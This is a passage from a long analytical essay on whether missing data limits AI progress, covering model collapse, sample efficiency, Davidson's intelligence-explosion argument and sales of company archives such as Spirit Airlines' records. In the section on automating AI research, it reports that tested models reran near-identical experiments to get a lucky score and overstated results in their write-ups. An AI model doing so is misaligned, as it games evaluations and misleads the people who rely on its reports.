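Training on unchecked output also tends to lose rare cases. Suppose one kind of case makes up one in 1,000 of a model's training examples, and the model reproduces that frequency exactly. If the developer trains a successor on 1,000 examples written by the model, there is about a 37% chance that none will be of this kind. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output and reproduces the frequencies it sees, about 73% of kinds this rare will have disappeared after five rounds. A kind that makes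 up half the data has almost no chance of disappearing this way.

Researchers call this model collapse. Keeping the original data in every round prevents it in this example, because the rare cases stay in the training set. Real models do more than copy frequencies, so the rate of loss will differ. But generating more text cannot bring back a kind of case that is missing from both the model and the data.

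Training on checked data can also narrow a model. Von Werra notes that developers often use benchmarks to find a model's weaknesses and then generate data to correct them. The model may learn the format of the test, which would explain why some models score well but disappoint their users.

### Discoveries and facts seen once

In science, a statement absent from the training data can still be a good guess. The theorems on hallucination almost rule out such guesses, because they treat every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for a limited set of plausible statements, called the frontier. Each statement in the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data.

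A model that makes discoveries on the frontier must also produce falsehoods there. If every frontier statement has a 20% chance of being true, the model will on average produce one discovery for every four falsehoods. The theory also sets a maximum:

expected share of discoveries ≤ β × (once-seen share + miscalibration + sampling error)

With a once-seen share of 20%, a β of 0.2 and negligible errors, at most 4% of the model's output would be discoveries. The share of discoveries also has a minimum, which shrinks as the model puts more probability on implausible statements outside the frontier. Facts that appear only once raise the maximum share of discoveries, just as they raise the minimum hallucination rate in Kalai and Vempala's theorem.

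Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this in materials science. They gave two models a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal's structure with the composition removed, and asked for the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a copy from September 2025. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, both models recovered more of the new formulas. A similar experiment on edits to DNA sequences showed the same pattern.

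Falsehoods increased along with discoveries when the test materials came from the same copy of the database as the training examples. Longer reasoning produced more discoveries but did not remove the advantage of examples seen once. Training for three or five passes through the data did remove it, as the theory predicts when training makes a model less calibrated.

The main result could have come from having more different combinations, so the researchers also compared sets of 10,000 examples that each contained 5,000 different combinations. A set in which 4,000 combinations appeared once and 1,000 appeared six times led to more discoveries than one in which every combination appeared twice.

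The experiments support the theory less directly than they seem to. Good–Turing estimates assume that the examples are drawn independently from a source, but the researchers chose the mix themselves. For example, discarding every repeated card from the earlier collection of a million would raise the share of cards seen once to 100% without changing how many facts remained to be found. The results are better evidence about how a developer should spread training examples across a field.

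A model trained only on the DNA task did much worse at finding materials, no matter how many once-seen examples it was trained on, and this result may matter more for premise 3. DNA examples generally helped only in combination with materials data. These models could go beyond their data, but they needed data from the right field to do it. In this test, "discovery" meant matching an entry already in a database. A chemist looking for unrecorded materials would have to test the candidates to find out which were real.

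### Where checking is slow or disputed

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That would cover a great deal of work, but some tests cost far more than others.

Suppose a computer checks one short proof a second, or about 31 million a year. A laboratory that runs 1,000 week-long cell experiments in parallel completes 52,000 in the same time. If one idea in a million is right, the computer will find about 31 right answers in a year, and the laboratory will probably find none. The laboratory would need a model whose guesses were already right far more often, so it would depend more on existing data. But the amount of feedback varies across biology. The DNA measurements that Uzunoglu and colleagues used come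 from a method that tests many thousands of sequences together, so a model that proposes DNA edits could get far more feedback than one that proposes treatments for a slow disease.

Language models can do some checking where no formal checker exists. For example, they can look for mistakes in a proof, which a careful reader can find in the text itself. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

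Managing people doesn't provide such a check. If a manager promotes one of two candidates, nobody will see how the other would have done. The results may take a year to appear, they depend on much besides the promotion, and colleagues may disagree about whether it went well. A developer could simulate the office and let a model practise on thousands of promotions, but the simulated employees would behave the way the simulator's makers, or the model playing the employees, already believed employees behave. If those beliefs were wrong, more practice would reinforce the mistake.

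Accounting is somewhere in between. A developer could generate thousands of fictional companies, like the ten that Mercor's experts made, and have a model practise carrying each discrepancy through to the final journal entry. That might well correct many of the reasoning failures in Mercor's test. But the companies would contain only the oddities their makers thought of, and automatic checks would catch only some of the errors. Software can easily reject an entry whose debits and credits don't match, but that check would miss the costs of the owner's van being in the wrong account, because the books balance either way.

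## Whether better learning algorithms can replace missing data

A newly hired accountant can learn a firm's habits in a few months without first practising on thousands of fictional companies. If an AI system could learn as quickly, it would need far less data, and developers could probably collect much of what it needed. Premise 4 is that better learning algorithms will not soon remove the need for the missing data. Tom Davidson argues in detail in a Forethought essay that they soon could, at least for most jobs.

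### Davidson's argument in steps

Davidson accepts that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. He expects AI companies to use different ones, which they would get as follows:

1. AI systems become as good at AI research as people. Davidson's milestone is the point at which a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.
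2. The systems improve the software used to train AI, their successors do better research, and progress accelerates. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion. It happens inside data centres, so it needs little data from the rest of the economy.
3. This research produces a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person.
4. AI companies use the algorithm to learn ordinary jobs from about as much data as people need.

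Davidson calculates that 1,000 people in an occupation could produce about 300 years of recorded experience in four months by recording their screens and wearing cameras. If firms agree to share such data, he expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

Davidson argues that learning algorithms transfer well between domains, even though trained networks transfer poorly. This is his reply to the objection that an algorithm developed on coding and mathematics might fail in a hospital. Besides AlphaZero, he cites the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers developed it for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory.

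AI companies could also test for transfer deliberately, which evolution never did. They could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, then try it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or the video game World of Warcraft, and keep only what worked on both kinds of task.

Davidson's examples show that one algorithm can learn many things, but not that it can learn all of them from little data. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games. EfficientZero V2 is a better test because it was designed to learn from little experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it in detail. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, the algorithm's average and median scores were above the human baseline, but it did badly on some games that require long exploration before any reward. An algorithm's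 sample efficiency can therefore vary a great deal even between video games.

### What a teenager knows before the first driving lesson

People are the best evidence that a learner can manage with little data. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the previous 16 years of physical experience, Patel puts the total at a thousandth or less of the data Waymo and Tesla have needed. The gap is larger in language. By adulthood a person has heard or read about 200 million words, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many.

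*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it is unfair to compare a teenager learning to drive with a neural network, because the teenager already understands a lot about objects, movement and other people's intentions, while the network starts with random numbers. The driving lessons amount to fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining.

The essay cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) removed the cues that people rely on in a simple platform game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. When they masked the main visual cues about objects together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Removing most of these cues from a similar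 game hardly affected an AI agent, which had never used them.

People were therefore fast at the normal game largely because of what they already knew. They also do badly when conditions are strange enough, although the players in this experiment still finished. A driver who has never driven on ice will probably brake as if the road were dry unless someone has warned her. But one warning may be enough, and people learn about many rare dangers this way without experiencing them.

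Evolution could be another source of data, since it shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, but its results have to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, it holds at most about 750 megabytes, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to contain anything like a trained network of that size, but it could contain a good learning algorithm, a useful initial wiring of the brain, and drives such as curiosity that direct attention to informative experiences.

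The senses also supply far more data than words do. The LessWrong essay suggests that a child's sights, sounds and sensations, counted as tokens, could match or exceed a frontier model's training text. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else. His stronger argument is that even after pretraining, developers hire hundreds of experts to teach a model each further skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

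Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a fairer comparison in a comment on the LessWrong essay. Suppose an existing algorithm spent the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then had 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes argues that it would not become a competent driver, because otherwise some company would have used this method instead of the much harder ones that Waymo and Tesla chose. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be a huge improvement on today's systems, but it would still require far more driving than the 30 hours in Byrnes's comparison.

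The author adds that such a model would be too large for a car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has about 150 trillion synapses. Some of the apparent inefficiency of self-driving may therefore arise because the network must be small enough to run on the car's own hardware.

Prior knowledge explains much of the human advantage in sample efficiency, but probably not all of it. This complicates Davidson's distinction between algorithms and trained networks. If people learn to drive quickly because of what they already know, some of their sample efficiency comes from the trained network, which he says transfers poorly. A new algorithm might need years of broad experience before it could learn a job in weeks. Videos and simulations could supply much of that experience, so this extra requirement doesn't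 refute his argument.

### Training with little data and plenty of computing power

Davidson names four ways AI could become more sample-efficient: better training from scratch, learning from material in the prompt, synthetic data, and entirely new approaches to AI. He is unsure that training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as human learning, and he says it is unclear how much its sample efficiency has improved so far.

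*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how a developer should train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. The question matters because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining has grown about fourfold a year. The researchers fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and found that repeating it too many times, or making the model too large, eventually made the model's predictions on new text worse.

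Three older techniques reduced this problem. Regularisation makes a model less likely to fit the quirks of its training text. Ensembling combines the predictions of several models, and distillation then trains a single model to imitate the ensemble.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, performed as well as a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. The ensemble had 18 billion parameters in total. A common rule of thumb is one parameter for every 20 tokens, which would give a model of 5 million parameters for 100 million tokens, so the ensemble was 3,600 times larger than the rule suggests.

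A hundred million words is also roughly what a 12-year-old has heard, according to the LessWrong essay. With that much language, a method that uses text ten times as efficiently performs like a standard model trained on about a billion tokens. That is about a ninth of the text in an open version of the training data for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, so the tenfold saving, though impressive, leaves most of the gap with people.

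### How much a larger model can save

Larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy, and the human brain is very large. The Chinchilla formula mentioned in the section on driving gives a rough estimate of how much this can help:

prediction error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

- **N** is the number of parameters.
- **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **A** and **B** are constants fitted to experiments.
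- **E** is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between parameters and data, the term for model size is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would eliminate the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value before the error returned to its previous level. Because the amount of data, D, has an exponent of 0.28, the developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel gives a similar figure, about ten.

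The largest model is rumoured to have about a fifteenth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, according to the LessWrong essay. If one treats a synapse as a parameter, which is a crude comparison, the formula gives these savings:

| Starting point | New size | Data needed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Best division of the computing budget | 15 times larger | 4 |
| Best division of the computing budget | Infinitely large | 8.5 |
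| 100 times as much text as the best division | Infinitely large | 140 |

The last row matters because companies often train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, to make the finished models cheaper to run. Patel's tenfold limit is therefore too low for those models. But even 140-fold is far short of 50,000-fold, so if the formula holds for models this large, size alone cannot explain how little language people need.

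Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *q0* (2026) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating data for up to about four passes is nearly as good as adding fresh data. After that, the benefit declines.

### Learning from the prompt and from imagined experience

Davidson's best evidence is in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its prompt without any change to its parameters. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once. By contrast, the small models in Lu and Zhang's experiment needed dozens of exposures to store an invented person's date of birth. A model can therefore already learn simple facts from one example if that example is in its prompt.

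Today's models lose what they learn in context once the material leaves the prompt, and a clerk's years of experience would not fit in a prompt. Davidson expects the amount and depth of in-context learning to improve greatly. He thinks this will probably require "neuralese", meaning that the model would build up a record of its own internal representations instead of relying on words. In-context learning also depends on pretraining, because a model can understand programming documentation only if it already knows a good deal about programming.

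Synthetic data can improve sample efficiency if one counts only the data people have to collect. Yang and colleagues trained a model to write one document from another on a related subject, then used it to produce extra training text. According to the LessWrong essay, the synthetic text gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that the researchers got from 20 times as much real text.

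Dreamer 4 is an agent that learns by practising inside its own model of a game. From 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, it learned to obtain diamonds, which requires thousands of steps, without playing the actual game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of how actions affect the game with recordings of the players' mouse and keyboard for only 100 of the 2,500 hours.

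Byrnes objects to counting only real experience when comparing machines with people. If AlphaZero had learned the rules of chess from 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900, he would still consider the total of 40 million games an important fact about how it learns. That is a fair point about intelligence, but only the real games matter for premise 4, because someone has to collect them.

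Like other simulators, Dreamer 4's model can contain only what went into it. If nothing in the recordings had indicated what lava does, the agent would not have learned it by practising inside the model.

### Whether a new approach is likely soon

A new approach to AI could bring a much larger improvement, and current methods seem to leave plenty of room for one. When a model attempts a long task and learns only whether it succeeded, the result carries at most one bit of information. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that reinforcement learning gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on the longest chains of reasoning. A person who fails at a long task, by contrast, can often work out which step went wrong.

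However, the inefficiency of current methods is not evidence that a better one is close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that most of this spending would be a waste if a learner as flexible as a person were about to arrive.

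The spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that expects a better learner in three years could still profit from a model that handles spreadsheets now. Patel himself argued in 2026 that very inefficient training can be profitable, since a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

### Why better data counts as algorithmic progress

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate from past improvements in AI software. If those improvements let models learn from less data, they would support Davidson's third step. But most studies measure how much computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, not how much data.

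Researchers usually define software progress as a fall in the computing power needed to reach the same test score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why this definition confuses algorithms with data. If a developer removes junk from its training text and then reaches the old score with a third of the computing power, software has improved threefold by this definition, although the learning algorithm hasn't changed. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* likewise argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever computing power doesn't explain.

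Distillation can exaggerate progress even more. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the computing power used to train BERT. Distillation saves computing power for whoever trains the second model, but it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same ability without the data the first model had to learn from.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain together. They then compared how newer and older designs improve as computing power grows, and extrapolated to the scale of 2023. This accounted for a gain of about 3,360 times:

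- The move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers contributed 352 times.
- A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed 3.7 times.
- The remaining improvements contributed about 2.6 times together.

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on datasets, but judged from other studies that most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

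Their result partly supports Davidson. It suggests that a single new design can matter more than many small refinements, so a new approach to learning could bring a large jump. But the gain is in computing power. Chinchilla scaling saved computing power by training smaller models on more text than developers had been using, which increased the demand for data.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80–90% of frontier models' performance on a broad knowledge and reasoning test to computing power. Progress shared across the industry cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computing power 41 times as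 effectively as those at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues count data towards both compute and technology. They estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling the training text for a model of the same size doubles its "compute". They also count high-quality datasets and the use of teacher models as part of a company's technology. The study is good evidence that scale matters, but we can't use it to determine whether learning algorithms have come to need less data.

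### An experiment that separates data from algorithms

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of newer data and newer model recipes separately. They took a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text. At the largest computing budget they used, newer data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

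If the two savings multiplied, they would come to about 44-fold. But Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, which is only about 15-fold over six years, so the exact division between data and recipes is uncertain. Patel and Han also note that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to store low-quality text, and that many improvements to model design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible.

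This is the best evidence here that data drove much of the progress, but the data improved mostly in quality, not coverage. Most of the newer collections are different selections from Common Crawl, the same archive of the public web. Better filters helped models learn from pages that were already public, but they could not have added a manufacturer's private ledgers. The gains from selecting from a fixed stock are also limited.

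### Inventing techniques that have no textbooks

Davidson's first two steps require AI systems to do research well, but he describes a problem with this. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI systems invent a technique of similar importance, no such literature will exist. He calls the resulting loss of ability the paradigm tax.

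The inventors could write a paper and add it to the next model's training data, but a model that learns inefficiently would gain little from a few papers. The inventors would have to generate many varied examples or improve the learning algorithm first, and either would take time and computing power. Davidson would be surprised if this and his other data bottlenecks together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

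The difficulty of learning unfamiliar ideas is a bigger problem for his argument than an ordinary delay. AI systems would have to invent a sample-efficient learner while still learning inefficiently themselves, and each unfamiliar idea would make them worse at the research. This may not stop them, since even a modest improvement in sample efficiency would make the next idea easier to learn. Whether the process accelerates depends on whether these improvements come faster than unfamiliar ideas accumulate.

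*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to run experiments, and no internet access.

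After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would produce a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models probably had the paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper.

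The newer models were probably also more capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show that knowing about a technique makes the difference. The test with Fable 5 avoids this problem because the model is the same, and even the full paper was not enough. This fits Davidson's claim that a model needs more than a single write-up to master a new technique. But the test covered only one technique, and poorly executed experiments could also explain the result.

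Other evidence suggests that AI research is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that agents have made most of their measured progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

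Sample efficiency could be one of those tasks. A researcher can fix the amount of training text, as Q Labs did, and measure which method predicts new text best, so sample efficiency is a more promising target for automated research than a vague goal such as good judgement. The best method on this measure might still fail to help a model learn a job, but developers could test that on other tasks, as Davidson proposes. Premise 4 therefore looks reasonably safe for existing methods, but much less safe as a forecast for the next several years.

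### Needing less data and needing none

DePue accepts that people learn more efficiently than models, and says a model might need hundreds of textbooks where a person needs one. A better algorithm could reduce that number to one, but in his view it could not make up for the lack of a textbook that nobody has written.

A better learning algorithm would help little in the earlier accounting example, where 10,000 kinds of oddity each occur once in 100,000 month-end closes. Suppose 1,000 accountants each record one close a month for four months, as in Davidson's scheme, and a new algorithm masters any oddity after a single example. The 4,000 recorded closes would contain only about 390 of the kinds, so the share of future closes with at least one unfamiliar oddity would fall from about 9.5% to 9.2%. The algorithm would need records of about 69,000 closes to see half of the kinds.

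An algorithm that needed ten examples of each kind would do far worse, because hardly any kind would appear ten times even in those 69,000 closes. Sample efficiency is therefore very valuable once the records exist, but with only 4,000 closes, it makes almost no difference to how many kinds appear in the learner's data.

A human accountant who closes one set of books a month for 40 years meets only about 48 oddities, and still does the job. She handles unfamiliar ones by reasoning from similar cases, looking through the files and asking colleagues. A system that generalises as well as people do, and has the same opportunities to find things out, could presumably do the same. Davidson's conclusion about most jobs therefore requires such a system, but not complete data.

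Opportunities to see data or ask questions matter most for arbitrary facts, such as the discount a sales office gives a particular customer. A better learner might learn the discount from one invoice, where a current model would need many examples in training, but it still won't know the discount if nobody lets it see an invoice or answers its question.

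## Who holds the missing data and on what terms it can be used

According to Premise 5, much of the missing data is private, like the sales office's invoices, or was never written down. But private data can sometimes be bought. In 2026, AI developers and their suppliers bought the internal records of an airline and of many failed startups, though the founder of one software company turned down $300,000 for similar records.

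### Four kinds of data and who controls them

| Kind of data | Example | What a developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Private records | A manufacturer's ledgers | The owner's permission, and usually the removal of personal details |
| Records of process | The tickets, messages and code changes behind one computer repair | The same, with the links between the records intact |
| Sensor and machine data | A pump's vibrations in the weeks before it fails | A deal with the operator, or new sensors if nobody kept the readings |
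| Tacit knowledge | An accountant's sense that a supplier's total looks high | Someone to watch the accountant work and ask questions |

Much of the recent data buying has focused on records of how people do their work, because published work seldom shows this. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report from 财联社, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The complaint is in an IT ticket, the engineers discuss the cause in a chat channel, the solution is in an email, and the corrected code is in a repository. An AI developer with only the emails would see the solution but not how the engineers reached it.

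Such records also preserve traces of tacit knowledge. An accountant who thinks a total looks high may mention it in a message to a colleague, but if she phones the supplier instead, the records won't include her reason for calling.

The firm that owns a record does not always control access to it. The Information reported in July 2025 that Salesforce, Figma and other makers of business software were limiting AI startups' access to customers' files, even when the customers had agreed to share them. Ownership can also be unclear. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) points out that dozens of people may have written the code and comments in one repository, which makes it hard for a seller to prove its right to all of them.

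### How much private data exists

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that people, companies and governments have digitised 180 zettabytes (180 billion terabytes) of data, and that the amount doubles every two years. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025) puts the training text of Llama 4 Behemoth, one of Meta's largest models, at about 180 terabytes. By those figures, the world has a billion times as much data as the model used, which is a thousand times the ratio in the title. IFP concludes that AI developers are limited by access to data rather than by its scarcity.

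That may be right, but the 180 zettabytes are poor evidence for it. IFP treats the whole amount as private, although some digitised data is on the public web. Bytes also measure how much space data takes up, not how much it covers. An hour of video at 5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 3,750 novels, whether it shows surgery or an empty corridor.

The Spirit Airlines records that Google bought in 2026 are similarly lopsided. According to court filings reported by PPC Land (2026), they include about 7.3 billion observations of competitors' fares, but only 667,563 IT tickets and 43,170 pull requests (proposed code changes, with reviewers' comments). The fare data might help a model forecast airfares, but the IT tickets would be far more useful for teaching it to repair a fault.

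IFP also argues that private data is unusually accurate because organisations depend on it and keep checking it. This is probably true of bank balances and stock levels, but less true of anything the organisation can get wrong without noticing. In the earlier accounting example, the costs of the owner's van can stay in the wrong account for years.

Buyers already consider more than volume. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which produces training data, told MIT Technology Review that one company's Slack messages can be worth more than another's messages, emails and calendars combined, if the conversations have variety and depth. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) summarises the interview. However, a buyer can judge variety only by reading the messages, and a seller will not want to show many of them before being paid.

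### Google's purchase of an airline's records

Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data with a bid of $10 million, and it plans to use the data to improve its AI models, according to *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026). Mercor, which published the accounting test described earlier, was the runner-up at $7.5 million.

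In the August filings, Spirit counted 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts and 500 million items from Microsoft Teams, its chat system. By November, a new filing listed 1.9 billion emails, as SmarterArticles reports, but the auction price had not changed. The sale also covers maintenance records, invoices, board presentations and about 30 million lines of code.

The Spirit archive leaves out customers' profiles, 15.8 million customer chat sessions and 30.9 million recorded calls. It contains a great deal about how Spirit's staff dealt with one another, but probably much less about how they dealt with passengers. A developer who wanted to train a model to calm a stranded family would need other data.

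A third party must remove personal details before Google receives the files. According to PPC Land, the agreement requires this process to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records of the same person or event stay linked. In the login example, the ticket would still be linked to the right email. But these links also make it easier to identify people.

The flight attendants' union objected that the agreement protected customers better than employees (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Google replied that it would receive no personal information. The union withdrew its objection in November, after Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identity documents, and employees' safety and disciplinary records. Google also promised not to try to re-identify anyone and accepted an independent check of the data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on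 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

Such protections can leave gaps in the available data. Safety records are an obvious source of data on accidents and near misses, which are rare events that a model has few examples of.

### Startups, brokers and the lack of a public test

The records of failed startups sell for much less. SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, opened a marketplace for their data in April 2026. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, citing *Forbes*, gives a typical price of $10,000 to $100,000, with the highest prices paid for data from health and finance companies. SimpleClosure had by then earned its clients more than $1 million from almost 100 sales. If the total was close to $1 million, the average sale was about $10,000, near the bottom of that range.

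MIT Technology Review found that SimpleClosure had handled more than 150 deals by October. One founder, Keelan Miskell, netted about $25,000 for a crypto startup's code and expected about $15,000 more for its documents and messages.

Companies that will stay in business get bigger offers for their data. Eight days after the software startup Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for its messages, files and meeting transcripts, according to 财联社. Warmly's founder turned down four such offers, according to a report by The Information that Financial News summarised in *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026).

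WIRED reviewed brokers' pitches to companies and found one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, with one mention of $2 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). These figures come from pitches rather than completed sales, and brokers benefit if the market looks large. In the pitches, brokers cited more than $45 billion of spending by AI labs on private data. Protege, a broker, told The Information that it had handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026, up from $30 million the year before.

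Most of the companies confirmed to have sold their records had failed. Futurism's *Whale Fall* questions whether such records are the best preparation for succeeding in business. They may be fine for routine work, since a failing airline still has to order parts and reset passwords, but they are a worse guide to setting prices or deciding when to expand. They also cover only part of the economy, since a three-year-old startup has no ageing machinery or twenty-year customers and has perhaps been audited once or twice.

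Nobody has shown publicly that these records are worth the money. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in October that no company had released a test comparing training on real company data with the alternatives. In November, Smalley cited experts who expect Spirit's messages to be useful for training AI agents, but gave no measurements.

Such a test would not be hard to design. A developer could train one copy of a model on a real archive and another on the same amount of material about invented companies, then give both copies tasks from a real company that neither had seen. Developers may have run such tests privately, but Google's willingness to pay $10 million is weak evidence that it had, because that is a small sum for Google and it accepted the data "as is", with no promise that the files were accurate or complete.

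### Data made to order

Developers can also pay people to produce data missing from the archives. According to Davidson's essay for Forethought, OpenAI's Project Mercury has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. These demonstrations would show the steps that a finished spreadsheet leaves out. A banker can also explain aloud why she distrusts a growth forecast, which turns a little of her tacit knowledge into data.

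She can bring her skill but usually not her former employer's files, which are confidential, so many of these demonstrations probably rely on public or invented figures. Expert time is also expensive. If a banker costs $100 an hour, the price of Spirit's archive would buy 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. The resulting demonstrations would show each task from beginning to end, but would cover only tasks that somebody had thought to commission.

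The other main product is practice environments, which are simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. To build one from the login fault, an engineer would recreate the broken website, give the model the employee's complaint and a copy of the code, and reward the model if the login worked afterwards. The model could then try thousands of approaches, whereas the original records contain only those the engineers tried.

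Surge AI buys company data to build training environments for AI agents. Another supplier sells "Roots", a mock holding company where agents practise providing financial services and managing complicated calendars, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on training environments, TechSpot reports.

Some buyers approach individuals. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes one such case, involving a journalist whose notes record the reporting process, which newspapers don't print.

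### What four months of recording would miss

Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people in each occupation for four months is much larger. It would produce 4,000 months of recordings per occupation, or 333 years, which Davidson rounds to 300. At 160 hours a month, that is 640,000 hours. Paying participants $50 an hour would cost $32 million per occupation, or $32 billion for 1,000 occupations. That is small compared with the value of automating those jobs.

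The recordings would cover common work very well. An event that happens to a worker once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times, but one that happens once in 1,000 working years would have only a 28% chance of appearing at all. If a job has thousands of such rare events, most of them would be missing from the recordings, as the earlier calculation about month-end closes showed.

Those figures assume that the recordings are independent, but all 1,000 people would be working in the same four months. If the recording ran from April to July, it would include hardly any accountants closing the books for a year that ends in December. If the economy was healthy, it would show nobody dealing with a recession. Developers could capture year-end work by spreading the recordings over a year, but to capture work during a recession they would have to wait for one or rely on older records.

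Also, 333 years of recordings is not the same as 333 years of experience, because no recording would follow a decision for longer than four months. It can take two years to learn that hiring someone was a mistake, and a roof built with a cheaper sealant may not leak until its third winter. The recordings would show thousands of choices without these later consequences, whereas an experienced worker has learned from both. Company archives are better in this respect. Spirit's emails, for example, go back to 2018.

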